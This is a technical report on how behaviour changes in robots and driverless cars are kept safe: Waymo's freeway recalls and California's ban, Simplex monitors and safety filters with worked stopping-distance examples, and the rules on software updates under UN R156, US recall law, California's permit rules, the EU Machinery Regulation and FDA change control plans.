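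Waymo recorded 11 events in 40 days in the autumn, similar to the 13 in 38 days in the spring. But its fleet had grown, and it had added freeway service in Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the rate per mile may have fallen. Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to calculate that rate, so the counts don't show how much effect the remedy had. The remaining fault was still serious enough for Waymo to stop freeway service again.

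The causes may also overlap. Tiền Phong reports that the first eight cars in the autumn failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Failure to recognise a zone was one of the causes the June remedy was meant to correct. As with the school-bus repair, completing the installation did not mean that the dangerous behaviour had ended.

More cars entered a construction zone three days after the restriction of 6 November. Waymo had tried to keep cars away from places with closed lanes, which works only if it knows where those places are. Planned closures appear in official notices, but police can close a lane within minutes. The following week Waymo banned all freeway driving, which doesn't depend on knowing where lanes are closed.

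### California's ban and the second recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, imposed its ban on 11 November and announced it on the 17th. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" to the public because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban covers driverless service and driverless testing on the state's freeways.

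Waymo suspended freeway rides outside California on Wednesday 11 November, the same day as the ban, according to a company spokesperson quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Some reports give the impression that it did so only after the announcement. The company continued freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel, effectively returning to the supervised stage, and kept its service running on city streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes this as Waymo's second pause in freeway service. The June filing also records the April restrictions, but not how much of the service they stopped.

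One conflict between the dates remains. The DMV's spokesman told Kelety that three cars entered the construction zone on US 101 on 5 November and that the patrol incident followed on the 6th. According to Tiền Phong's summary of the recall filing, three cars entered a zone on the 9th. These could be separate incidents, in which case the cars of 5 November would be among the first eight, or one of the dates could be wrong. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three entries the DMV cited happened on separate occasions. According to CBS News, the DMV said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction. That would fit the 9th, because Waymo imposed a restriction on the 6th, but the DMV may have meant the one in May.

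*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. These include cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn events. All the vehicles had received a temporary remedy by 11 November. Waymo was still working on a permanent one when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

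On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, for cars that did not keep obeying a police officer's hand signals. In May, a car stopped correctly at an officer's command, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. Once the intersection ahead looked clear, the car set off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will review the corrections before deciding whether to lift the ban. Its published conditions do not specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly, how varied those closures must be or how many failures are allowed.

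## Independent limits on what the robot may do

A staged release limits how many robots receive a faulty version, but every robot that has it can still act on the fault. Engineers can therefore give each robot a second protection: a small, separately checked program that restricts what the main software may do, whichever version is running. Such a program can work without identifying the fault, because it checks only whether the robot is about to leave the range of positions, speeds or forces that engineers consider safe. (A ceiling on an adaptive gain is a simpler limit of the same kind, inside a single controller.)

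### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In a robot, the main controller, which may be a large neural network that nobody can verify, normally drives the motors. The fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have shown that it can bring the robot back to safety from a known range of situations. A runtime monitor switches between the two. The design was partly meant to let operators upgrade the software of a running plant without fully trusting the new version.

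*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. A robot's monitor can check whether the fallback controller could still rescue the robot after a command, although there is usually no quick test of whether the movement is the right one. Sha's rule is therefore to reject any command that might make the system unstable and allow all others.

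His example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and was new with that model. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could stabilize it.

### The switching rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if the robot is not breaking any safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the robot safe from then on. A robot that is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 5 metres per second is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because ordinary brakes could not stop the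 robot in time.

At each check, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. It reads the robot's state and the main controller's command.
2. It predicts the state at the next check if the robot carries out the command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, it passes the command to the motors.
4. If not, it gives control to the fallback controller, which can still cope because the present state is recoverable.

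Another rule determines when the main controller regains control. If this happened as soon as the robot was recoverable again, the two controllers might alternate many times a second, and switching between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fallback in control for a minimum period, the dwell time. A later design, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), returns control only once the robot is inside a smaller region in which the fallback has been proved to steadily reduce the error.

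Take a wheeled robot whose fallback controller simply brakes. A person is standing 1.5 m ahead. The robot brakes at 3 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the robot detects a danger. At speed v, it needs

vt + v²/(2b)

metres to stop, where t is the delay and b the braking. Setting this equal to 1.5 m gives a top speed of about 2.46 m/s. At that speed, the robot covers 0.49 m before the brakes act and 1.01 m while they slow it down.

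A monitor that checks only at intervals has to switch a little earlier than one that checks continuously. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot is 1.5 m from a person, approaching at 2.3 m/s. The robot needs 1.34 m to stop, so its present state is recoverable. But by the next check it would be 1.27 m away and unable to stop in time, so the monitor has to switch now. With this interval, the speed limit at 1.5 m is about 2.23 m/s. The person's movement matters more. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit falls from 2.46 to 1.25 m/s even with continuous checks.

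### How an update can void the limit

Suppose an update installs a larger perception network, which raises the delay from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. If the speed limit stays at 2.46 m/s, the robot needs about 2.24 m to stop and hits the person at about 2.1 m/s. The monitor gives no warning, because the robot never exceeds the limit stored in its settings. A heavier load that weakens the braking has a similar effect.

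| Condition | Delay | Braking | Distance needed to stop from 2.46 m/s | Correct limit at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 1.50 m | 2.46 m/s |
| Slower software | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 2.24 m | 1.85 m/s |
| Heavier load | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | 2.00 m | 2.08 m/s |
| Both | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.74 m | 1.65 m/s |

A behaviour change can thus invalidate the safeguard meant to contain it. The recoverable region depends on the delay, brakes, load and floor, and engineers have to work it out again when any of these changes.

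Engineers can reduce the problem by having the monitor measure the delay instead of assuming it. If each camera image carries a time stamp, the monitor can calculate the age of the information behind a command and lower the speed limit when that age increases. The robot in the example would then slow to 1.85 m/s after the update. People would notice the change, which is a much better way to discover the fault. Engineers can also give the monitor its own sensor and a direct connection to the brakes, so that a slower main program doesn't add to the delay.

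### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the main controller in charge and alters its command as little as needed. The usual method starts with a function h that measures the robot's remaining margin. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter then enforces the control-barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The robot may use up its margin only at a rate proportional to what is left. Suppose h is the distance to a line on the floor that the robot must not cross, and α is 1 per second. At 1.5 m from the line, the robot may approach it at up to 1.5 m/s; at 0.5 m, up to 0.5 m/s; and at the line, not at all. If the main controller commands 2 m/s towards the line and 1 m/s sideways when the robot is 1.5 m away, the filter reduces the speed towards the line to 1.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because it selects the permitted command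 closest to the original.

The designer has to choose an α that suits the brakes. With α = 2, the filter would allow 3 m/s at 1.5 m from the line. The robot would then have to slow down at 6 m/s², twice what the brakes in the example can deliver, so it couldn't obey the filter's condition. For such a robot, it is better to define h as the distance to the person minus the distance needed to stop, so that h reaches zero exactly when the state stops being recoverable.

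According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the barrier condition is no stricter than necessary. Under mild mathematical assumptions, if some control rule can keep a system inside a region, that region's function h satisfies the condition. The theorem does not supply h, and Jäger and colleagues note that finding a valid one for a machine with complicated motion and limited motors is still an open problem.

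They give three reasons for preferring Simplex on a small robot. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some machines nobody can guarantee it will finish in time. Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch the filter on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

A filter can also stop a robot where nobody intended. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a pillar, with its target directly behind the pillar. The main controller commands only forward motion, and the filter removes it, so the robot has no sideways motion to take it around the pillar. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that such unintended resting points can be stable, meaning that the robot returns to one after a small push. The robot avoids a collision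 but stays stuck, and it may be blocking a fire exit.

*Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) reports that industrial users often reject safety filters because they worry about side effects on a controller that already works. It proposes a filter that is guaranteed not to change commands within a normal operating region. Such a filter also makes updates easier to assess. If it never acts in normal operation, any intervention after an update is a sign that the new version is behaving differently, and the maker can feed the number of interventions into its fleet alarms.

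### Results on real robots

Jäger and colleagues tested their Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The monitor checked every 50 milliseconds. They first ran 4,000 simulations in which the main controller steered the wrong way for three seconds. The simulation used the same equations as the monitor's predictions, and looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.982 m of its path.

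The real robot repeatedly exceeded the limit when using the same one-step check, and once ended up more than 11 m from its path. Unlike the model, a real robot takes time to change speed, and its wheels slip. The table totals the results for three fallback arrangements, each tested on circular paths of three sizes with faults switched on at random.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
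|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A more detailed simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, had suggested that 0.5 seconds would be enough. That estimate was close, but only the 0.75-second prediction held in every arrangement. The mathematical proof was correct for the model, but it didn't apply to the robot until the team had found a sufficient margin by trial. By the 3/n rule, seventy interventions without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

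The team then let a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, steer along an urban test track. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in all three runs. The fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. (These figures exclude the start and end of each run, where jumps in the path also triggered it.) The network therefore did nearly all the driving, although three runs are too few to reveal much about rare events.

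Robot arms are harder to protect because every part of the arm can hit something. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) enclosed the gripper, wrist and forearm in five virtual ellipsoids and the object to be avoided in a sixth. A filter was designed to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's while the π0.5 policy carried out its task. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

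In simulation, where the object moved in most tests, the filter lowered the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. But it also lowered overall success in some conditions, for example from 65.4% to 58.5% when the object moved 15 cm away during the task.

More than a quarter of the filtered attempts still ended in a collision, and the design explains some of the ways this can happen. The filter updates the object's position only every fifth step and assumes that the object stays at the same height. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. If no command satisfies the constraints, the program executes the policy's original command, so the robot is unprotected in some of the hardest situations. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as a measured result and claims no guarantee for the moving-object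 system. A verified fallback, such as a controlled stop, would be safer when the filter finds no solution. A longer gripper would need new ellipsoids to protect its tip.

A filter can also make a learned policy worse at its task, because it pushes the arm off the path shown in the demonstrations and into situations that were rare or absent in training. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by recording some of the demonstrations along curved paths or paths offset to the left or right, with no obstacle present and without increasing the total number of demonstrations. On a real arm whose usual path was blocked, policies trained this way succeeded without a collision up to 90% of the time, compared with 0% for ordinary policies.

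Engineers have to test a policy and its filter together. A retrained policy may perform better than the baseline without the filter but worse when the filter intervenes, because the new training data cover fewer alternative paths. A regression suite without obstacles would not detect this problem.

### False alarms and missed failures

Some faults give no sign that they will break a limit until it is too late. On-board failure detectors look for earlier signs, such as camera images unlike those in training, erratic commands or a lack of progress. These detectors can miss failures or raise false alarms, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

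A detector that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will average 3.6 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the robot stops, but this delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, in which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels another 40 cm. It also prevents fewer false stops than it would if errors were independent, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical.

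Jäger and colleagues faced this trade-off when their monitor estimated how sharply the path ahead curves. An estimate from a few neighbouring points on the path followed sharp turns accurately, but sensor noise made the monitor intervene unnecessarily. Using many points removed the noise but could miss a sharp turn. They used many points on the real robot. The monitor still had a false alarm when the navigation software replanned the path and the curvature jumped. The fallback took over for a single control cycle, which did no harm to a slow robot on wheels.

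The monitor can also contain mistakes. Qin and colleagues found that their action filter blocked nearly everything a simulated arm tried to do, and they traced this to two errors. They had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the arm's workspace, and an 8 cm safety margin enlarged it. The filter also never received the arm's position and instead used a default value of zero, which lay inside the forbidden zone, so it blocked every action wherever the arm was. Even with the correct position, the filter still stopped the arm on 75 to 100% of steps because the zone was misplaced.

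The experiment provides little evidence of how much a sound filter reduces performance. Without the filter, only one task's policy ever succeeded, and it did so in just 2% of attempts. But the two errors suggest simple tests that engineers can run on any monitor after any update. They can replay a movement they know to be safe and confirm that the monitor allows it. They can compare the position the monitor receives with the one the robot reports. With nobody nearby, they can also command a movement that breaks a limit and confirm that the monitor stops it.

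A failure detector can go out of date when the policy changes. If it learned what the old policy's internal signals look like in normal operation, it may mistake the new policy's normal signals for a fault, or miss a real fault. The detector's error rates therefore need checking again after the policy is retrained.

### A shared sensor or computer

A monitor that relies on the main controller's sensors repeats their errors. If a faulty camera places the person at 2 m when the person is actually at 1.5 m, the monitor in the stopping example will allow a speed of 2.92 m/s. The robot then hits the person at about 1.7 m/s, even though both programs worked as designed.

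A safety filter's performance depends on the robot's perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that receive the exact state of the scene with filters that work from camera images. Both kinds reduced collisions, but robots with camera-based filters completed fewer tasks, and their collision rates remained high in a grasping task and a wiping task.

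The standard response is to give the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures distance directly and stops the robot when anything comes too close. This helps less if the two sensors tend to fail together. Suppose that the camera and the scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same person about once in a million encounters. If steam or a glass door makes both fail once in 10,000 encounters, they will miss the same person about a hundred times as often. Engineers should test the pair in the conditions most likely to affect both, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

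A shared computer creates a similar weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback, the protection is lost. Sha states that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must always run on time. He and his colleagues proposed building the fallback into a programmable chip, where it would keep working even if the operating system failed.

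Over 81,749 checks on the delivery robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, almost 150 times as long. Both times fit easily into a 50-millisecond cycle, but they were measured on one computer running one set of programs. A larger policy on the same processor could lengthen the worst case.

Separate hardware also makes it harder for a release to alter the safeguard by accident. Much of that benefit disappears if the maker sends new monitor settings in the same package as the main program, because one mistake can then affect both. A maker can avoid this by releasing monitor updates separately, with their own tests and approval, and by preventing the main computer from changing the monitor.

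### When stopping is dangerous

A braking controller is a good fallback only if the robot is safe once it has stopped. A walking robot isn't, because it keeps its balance by moving. If its motors lose power, it falls. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall toppled from upright, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, and the fall could seriously hurt a person beside it.

Its fallback controller therefore has to step to a stop. In a simple model of walking, a robot whose weight is directly above its foot has to place the next foot

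v√(z/g)

ahead to come to rest, where z is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is 30 cm. But the distance grows exponentially while the robot waits. If the foot lands 0.1 seconds later, it has to be 42 cm ahead of the old one, and after 0.3 seconds it has to be 82 cm ahead, which may be more than the leg can reach. For a wheeled robot, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds the same distance. For a walking robot, it multiplies the distance by about 1.4, so an update that slows the software can put the robot beyond recovery much sooner.

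A walking robot is in a recoverable state only if the floor is clear where its next foot must land, it has enough power for the step and its motors still work. Once it has stopped, the robot can widen its stance or crouch before switching off. None of this helps if a leg motor fails in mid-stride. The only remaining protection then is to keep people further away than the robot can fall or stumble.

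A car that stops in traffic is an obstacle, and even the braking can cause a crash. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 25 m/s with another car 1.5 seconds behind it, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the driverless car brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind needs 13 m more than it has to stop, and hits it. If the driverless car brakes at 5 m/s², the car behind stops with 10 m to spare. A monitor that always commands the hardest braking would therefore make some false alarms dangerous, as could have happened with Tesla's 10.3 update.

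The robot can be given several fallback controllers, such as braking in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or staying put, and the monitor can choose one that can still succeed. However, the choice again depends on understanding the situation. Yang, Liu and colleagues cite the case of a taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian while carrying out a manoeuvre that is usually safe. More fallbacks also mean more transitions between them. In the tests on the delivery robot, all three violations with the 0.5-second prediction happened when the monitor could choose between two fallback controllers. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to switches between the two during a recovery. Adding fallbacks to cover more situations therefore sacrifices some of the simplicity that made the fallback trustworthy.

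### Harm that breaks no motion limit

A robot can cause harm while moving slowly and staying away from people. It might put the wrong medicine on a bedside table, or unplug a freezer. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, they were not about to hit anything, so a monitor that checked only for collisions would not have stopped them.

Force limits deal with part of this problem, because they apply even if the robot has misjudged the distance, the object or the task. They have to cover impact as well as steady pushing. When a moving arm hits a part of the body that can't give way, the peak force is roughly

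F = v√(mk),

where m is the arm's moving mass and k the stiffness of the contact. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg at 0.5 m/s, against a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, produces 250 newtons. A 100-newton limit on how hard the motors push would not prevent this, because the force comes from mass that is already moving. To stay below 100 newtons, the arm has to slow to 0.2 m/s or carry padding that lowers the stiffness to 4,000 N/m. This limit goes out of date like the others: a gripper that adds 4.4 kg to the moving mass raises the force at 0.5 m/s from 250 to 300 newtons.

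To prevent harm that involves neither speed nor force, engineers have to write rules about the task itself. They can lock a robot out of a medicine cupboard or require a person's confirmation before it cuts power to anything. The language-conditioned filters go further and accept rules in ordinary words, including rules about the order of a robot's actions. But these filters need a large learned model to recognise the objects and events in a rule. Engineers can prove that a braking controller stops a robot within 1.5 m, but they can only test how often such a model recognises a medicine bottle or a school bus, and they have to repeat the test when the model changes.

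## What regulations and standards require when behaviour changes

A car, a factory arm and a surgical robot come under different laws, and no common rule covers a change in their behaviour. A regulator may examine how the maker manages changes, judge the change itself, or step in only after a defect is found. Retraining the same network can therefore require a new approval in one machine and no paperwork in another.

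### Updates to approved vehicles

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it, using documents and tests of sample vehicles. A later software update can make cars on the road differ from the approved type. To address this, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the maker to run a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates.

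For every update, the maker records its purpose, the functions it may affect, whether an approval covers any of those functions, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. The maker must also check whether earlier test results still cover the changed vehicle. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that if the update affects the approval, the maker must apply for an extension or a new approval. An identification number links the software to the approval. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of a steering software number that an inspector can read from the car.

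The approach differs from that of most vehicle regulations. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, auditors assess the maker's management system and interview the people responsible for it, rather than testing how each new version drives. If an impact analysis misses a dependency that nobody recorded, the maker can follow every procedure and still wrongly conclude that the update affects no approved function.

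In the EU, the regulation has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers update approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to all new types. Since 7 July 2026 it has also covered new complete vehicles, including those of older types, whose makers send such updates. From July 2029 it will cover vehicles that several companies build in stages. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists a February 2026 action plan for problems in applying the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) notes that a new series of amendments may require makers to change their management systems.

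The Vehicle Certification Agency calls ISO 24089, an international standard for engineering software updates, the closest match to the regulation. Sanghi points out that neither document requires a particular release pattern, so a maker could comply without a canary stage. He recommends staged release partly because it produces records an auditor can check: an impact assessment, a log of each decision to continue or stop, and a report on the outcome.

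### Recalls in the United States

US car makers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before sale. The main federal control on a bad update is the maker's duty to report safety defects. *Tesla Issues Recall For Over 11,000 Cars* (Loveday, 2021) quotes NHTSA's position that a maker must file a recall notice if it sends an over-the-air update to correct a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA had asked Tesla why it filed no recall for an update that helped its cars respond to emergency vehicles' lights at night. Several Teslas had already crashed into stopped emergency vehicles.

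This duty depends on the defect, not on the size of the change. A maker can replace its whole prediction system without telling NHTSA, but it has to file if it corrects one dangerous line of code. The filing doesn't delay the repair, as the school-bus recall showed, and it creates a public account of the fault that other makers and researchers can use. But a recall cannot prevent the first harm, and it begins only when the maker or NHTSA recognises a defect.

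### California's rules of April 2026

California requires a permit before a driverless car may carry the public. The state's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some took effect at once and others would follow in stages. The details are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which lists seven changes that need an amended permit:

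- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a condition, such as bad weather, in which the permit says the car cannot operate
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

All seven concern the permit's terms, mostly where, when and how fast a car may drive. Software updates are not on the list, so a release like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall would not need an amendment. To add freeways, the maker would need an amendment. It would have to submit an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe), test a light vehicle for at least 25,000 miles, and get the DMV's approval before deploying the change.

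The rules also require a maker to certify that it will make the updates needed to improve safety and comply with new traffic laws. If a customer owns or leases a car, the maker must not let the car drive itself on public roads until it has the updates that the maker has validated and released.

The new enforcement powers matter most after a faulty change. Previously, the DMV's main tools were suspending or revoking a whole permit. It can now reduce a maker's fleet, bar its cars from a type of road, limit the hours or weather in which they drive, or require a person in the car. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately, as it did with its freeway ban on Waymo in November. The maker may request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the maker submits data on how it has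 corrected the problem.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The maker must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can then ask which software version the car was running. That information was missing in Austin's dispute over whether Waymo's repair had worked.

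The DMV can immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. This protects the public from a known defect, but it could also give a maker a reason to finish the repair before declaring the defect.

### Changes to machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most factory and warehouse robots, while cars and aircraft have their own laws. The regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, so for now it mainly matters to companies designing robots for sale after that date.

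A robot's manufacturer assesses its risks, prepares technical documents and declares that it meets the safety requirements. If somebody later makes a substantial modification, that person or company takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. A modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine is on the market or in use.
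2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The increased risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A private user who modifies a robot for personal use is exempt. The test is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

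The second condition excludes any change that the original manufacturer planned, however much it alters the robot's behaviour, and the fourth excludes many unplanned changes. If an operator retrains a robot and it then drops heavy boxes more often, the risk to people's feet increases, but the remedy may be to restore the old model instead of adding a guard. In that case, the retraining would not be a substantial modification under the definition's wording.

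Companies may receive advice that is broader than the legal test. Intertek's *Responsible Robotics* (2025), by Paul Yu, an engineer at the testing firm, warns that any significant change to safety, function or behaviour after delivery could make somebody else the manufacturer. His examples include retraining a vision model that affects how a robot moves. The warning is sensible because a company that retrains a robot often cannot tell in advance whether it will need new protection. To know its legal duties, however, the company has to go through the four conditions.

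The Regulation also has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define this term technically and suggests that the term may cover more than many engineers assume. It clearly seems to cover a robot that learns during use. It is less clear whether it covers a network that is trained in the factory and stays fixed until the next release.

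When a machine is designed to change its behaviour, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include the hazards the manufacturer can foresee from those changes. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at all times. The design must also prevent the robot or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must keep evidence of software changes and a log of safety software versions going back five years.

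Most machines need no outside assessment. According to the European Parliament summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The category depends on the component's function. A learned network that detects people and stops the robot performs a safety function, but a network that only chooses how to grasp a box does not, even if it moves the same arm.

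ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for its application, which includes the tool, task and workplace. A robot that was safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so the risk assessment has to cover the whole application. After a change that could affect safety, the company responsible for the application needs to review the assessment and repeat the tests that support it. The 2025 edition also incorporates guidance on contact between robots and people, so a company that increases a robot's speed has reason to measure impact forces again.

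### A change control plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before sale, and certain later changes need a new application. This process suits a device that changes every few years, but a maker that retrains its device's software every few months would be waiting for review much of the time.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a maker's intended changes with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe these changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

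The FDA's August 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans explains when a change to a device still needs a new marketing submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). It recommends a procedure but creates no legal duty by itself. It follows a December 2024 version, which Ropes & Gray discussed in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), remarking that such plans may particularly suit devices designed to evolve.

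The plan resembles a gate in a staged release, because the maker must commit to its tests before knowing the results. An outside body also examines those tests. But a plan describes intended changes, and the worst faults in retrained networks are unintended. A maker can list "better detection of people in poor light" and still release a network that no longer detects crouching people. The tests reveal this fault only if they include crouching people.

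### One change under both approaches

Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed to travel at 1 m/s near people, and a laser scanner makes it brake when someone comes within 0.5 m. The robot brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 0.37 m to stop. A retrained network then recognises people more reliably, and the company wants to raise the speed to 1.5 m/s. The robot would then need 0.68 m to stop, however well the network recognises people. If the scanner's limit stayed at 0.5 m, the robot would hit a stationary person at about 1 m/s.

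Under the Machinery Regulation, the result depends on who makes the change and what protection it needs.

| Situation | Likely result under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| The original manufacturer planned for 1.5 m/s and included it in its risk assessment | Not a substantial modification; the manufacturer stays responsible |
| The warehouse retrains the robot and adds a second scanner, which requires changes to the safety control system | A substantial modification; the warehouse takes on the manufacturer's duties |
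| The warehouse retrains the robot and only widens the existing scanner's limit to 0.8 m | Unclear, because it changes the safety settings but adds no device |
| The robot learns to go faster by itself | The design should have prevented this if it could create a hazard |

In the second case, the warehouse has to assess the risks again, prepare the technical documents and declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies. It needs an outside assessor only if the change falls into one of the special categories, which could happen if the robot relied on a self-evolving network to detect people and stop. The third case is just as dangerous as the second, but the warehouse might avoid becoming the manufacturer because the old scanner happened to have enough range.

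Now suppose the same robot works in a hospital and counts as a medical device. (The FDA's plan does not apply to ordinary warehouse robots.) Its maker could include the change in a plan before the first sale:

- The maker may retrain the network that detects people, using the same cameras, and raise the speed near people to no more than 1.5 m/s.
- Before each release, the robot must stop in time in 3,000 staged encounters with dummies, on the most slippery permitted floor and with the heaviest permitted load. The scanner's limit must increase with the speed.
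- The maker expects stopping distances to almost double and impacts to carry up to 2.25 times as much energy, and it explains how the scanner and padding deal with this.

If the FDA accepted the plan, the maker would not have to apply again to release a version that passed. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 successes would put the failure rate below about 0.1% per encounter, and the FDA would have to decide beforehand whether that was low enough. The plan would not allow the release of a version that failed once, and it would not cover a later version with new cameras or a speed of 1.8 m/s.

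Both approaches favour changes that the maker anticipated. The FDA reviews the plan for those changes, but in most cases nobody outside the company has to review what a machinery manufacturer says it foresaw.

### Why on-board adaptation fits poorly

All these rules work best if a robot's behaviour stays the same between releases. An authority or maker can then test one version, give it a number and assume that every robot with that number behaves alike. This assumption fails for a robot that adapts during use. The controller with a sensor offset, for example, became unstable after 40 hours although its software version had not changed.

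| Rules | Question about a change | Who answers it first | What applies if the robot adapts without a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Does the update affect the vehicle's approval? | The maker, using an audited procedure | There is no update to assess, and the identification number stays the same |
| US recall duty | Is there a safety defect? | The maker, or NHTSA after an investigation | The duty begins once somebody identifies a defect |
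| California's permit rules | Does the change go beyond the permit's terms? | The maker applies and the DMV decides | No amendment while the car stays within its permit |
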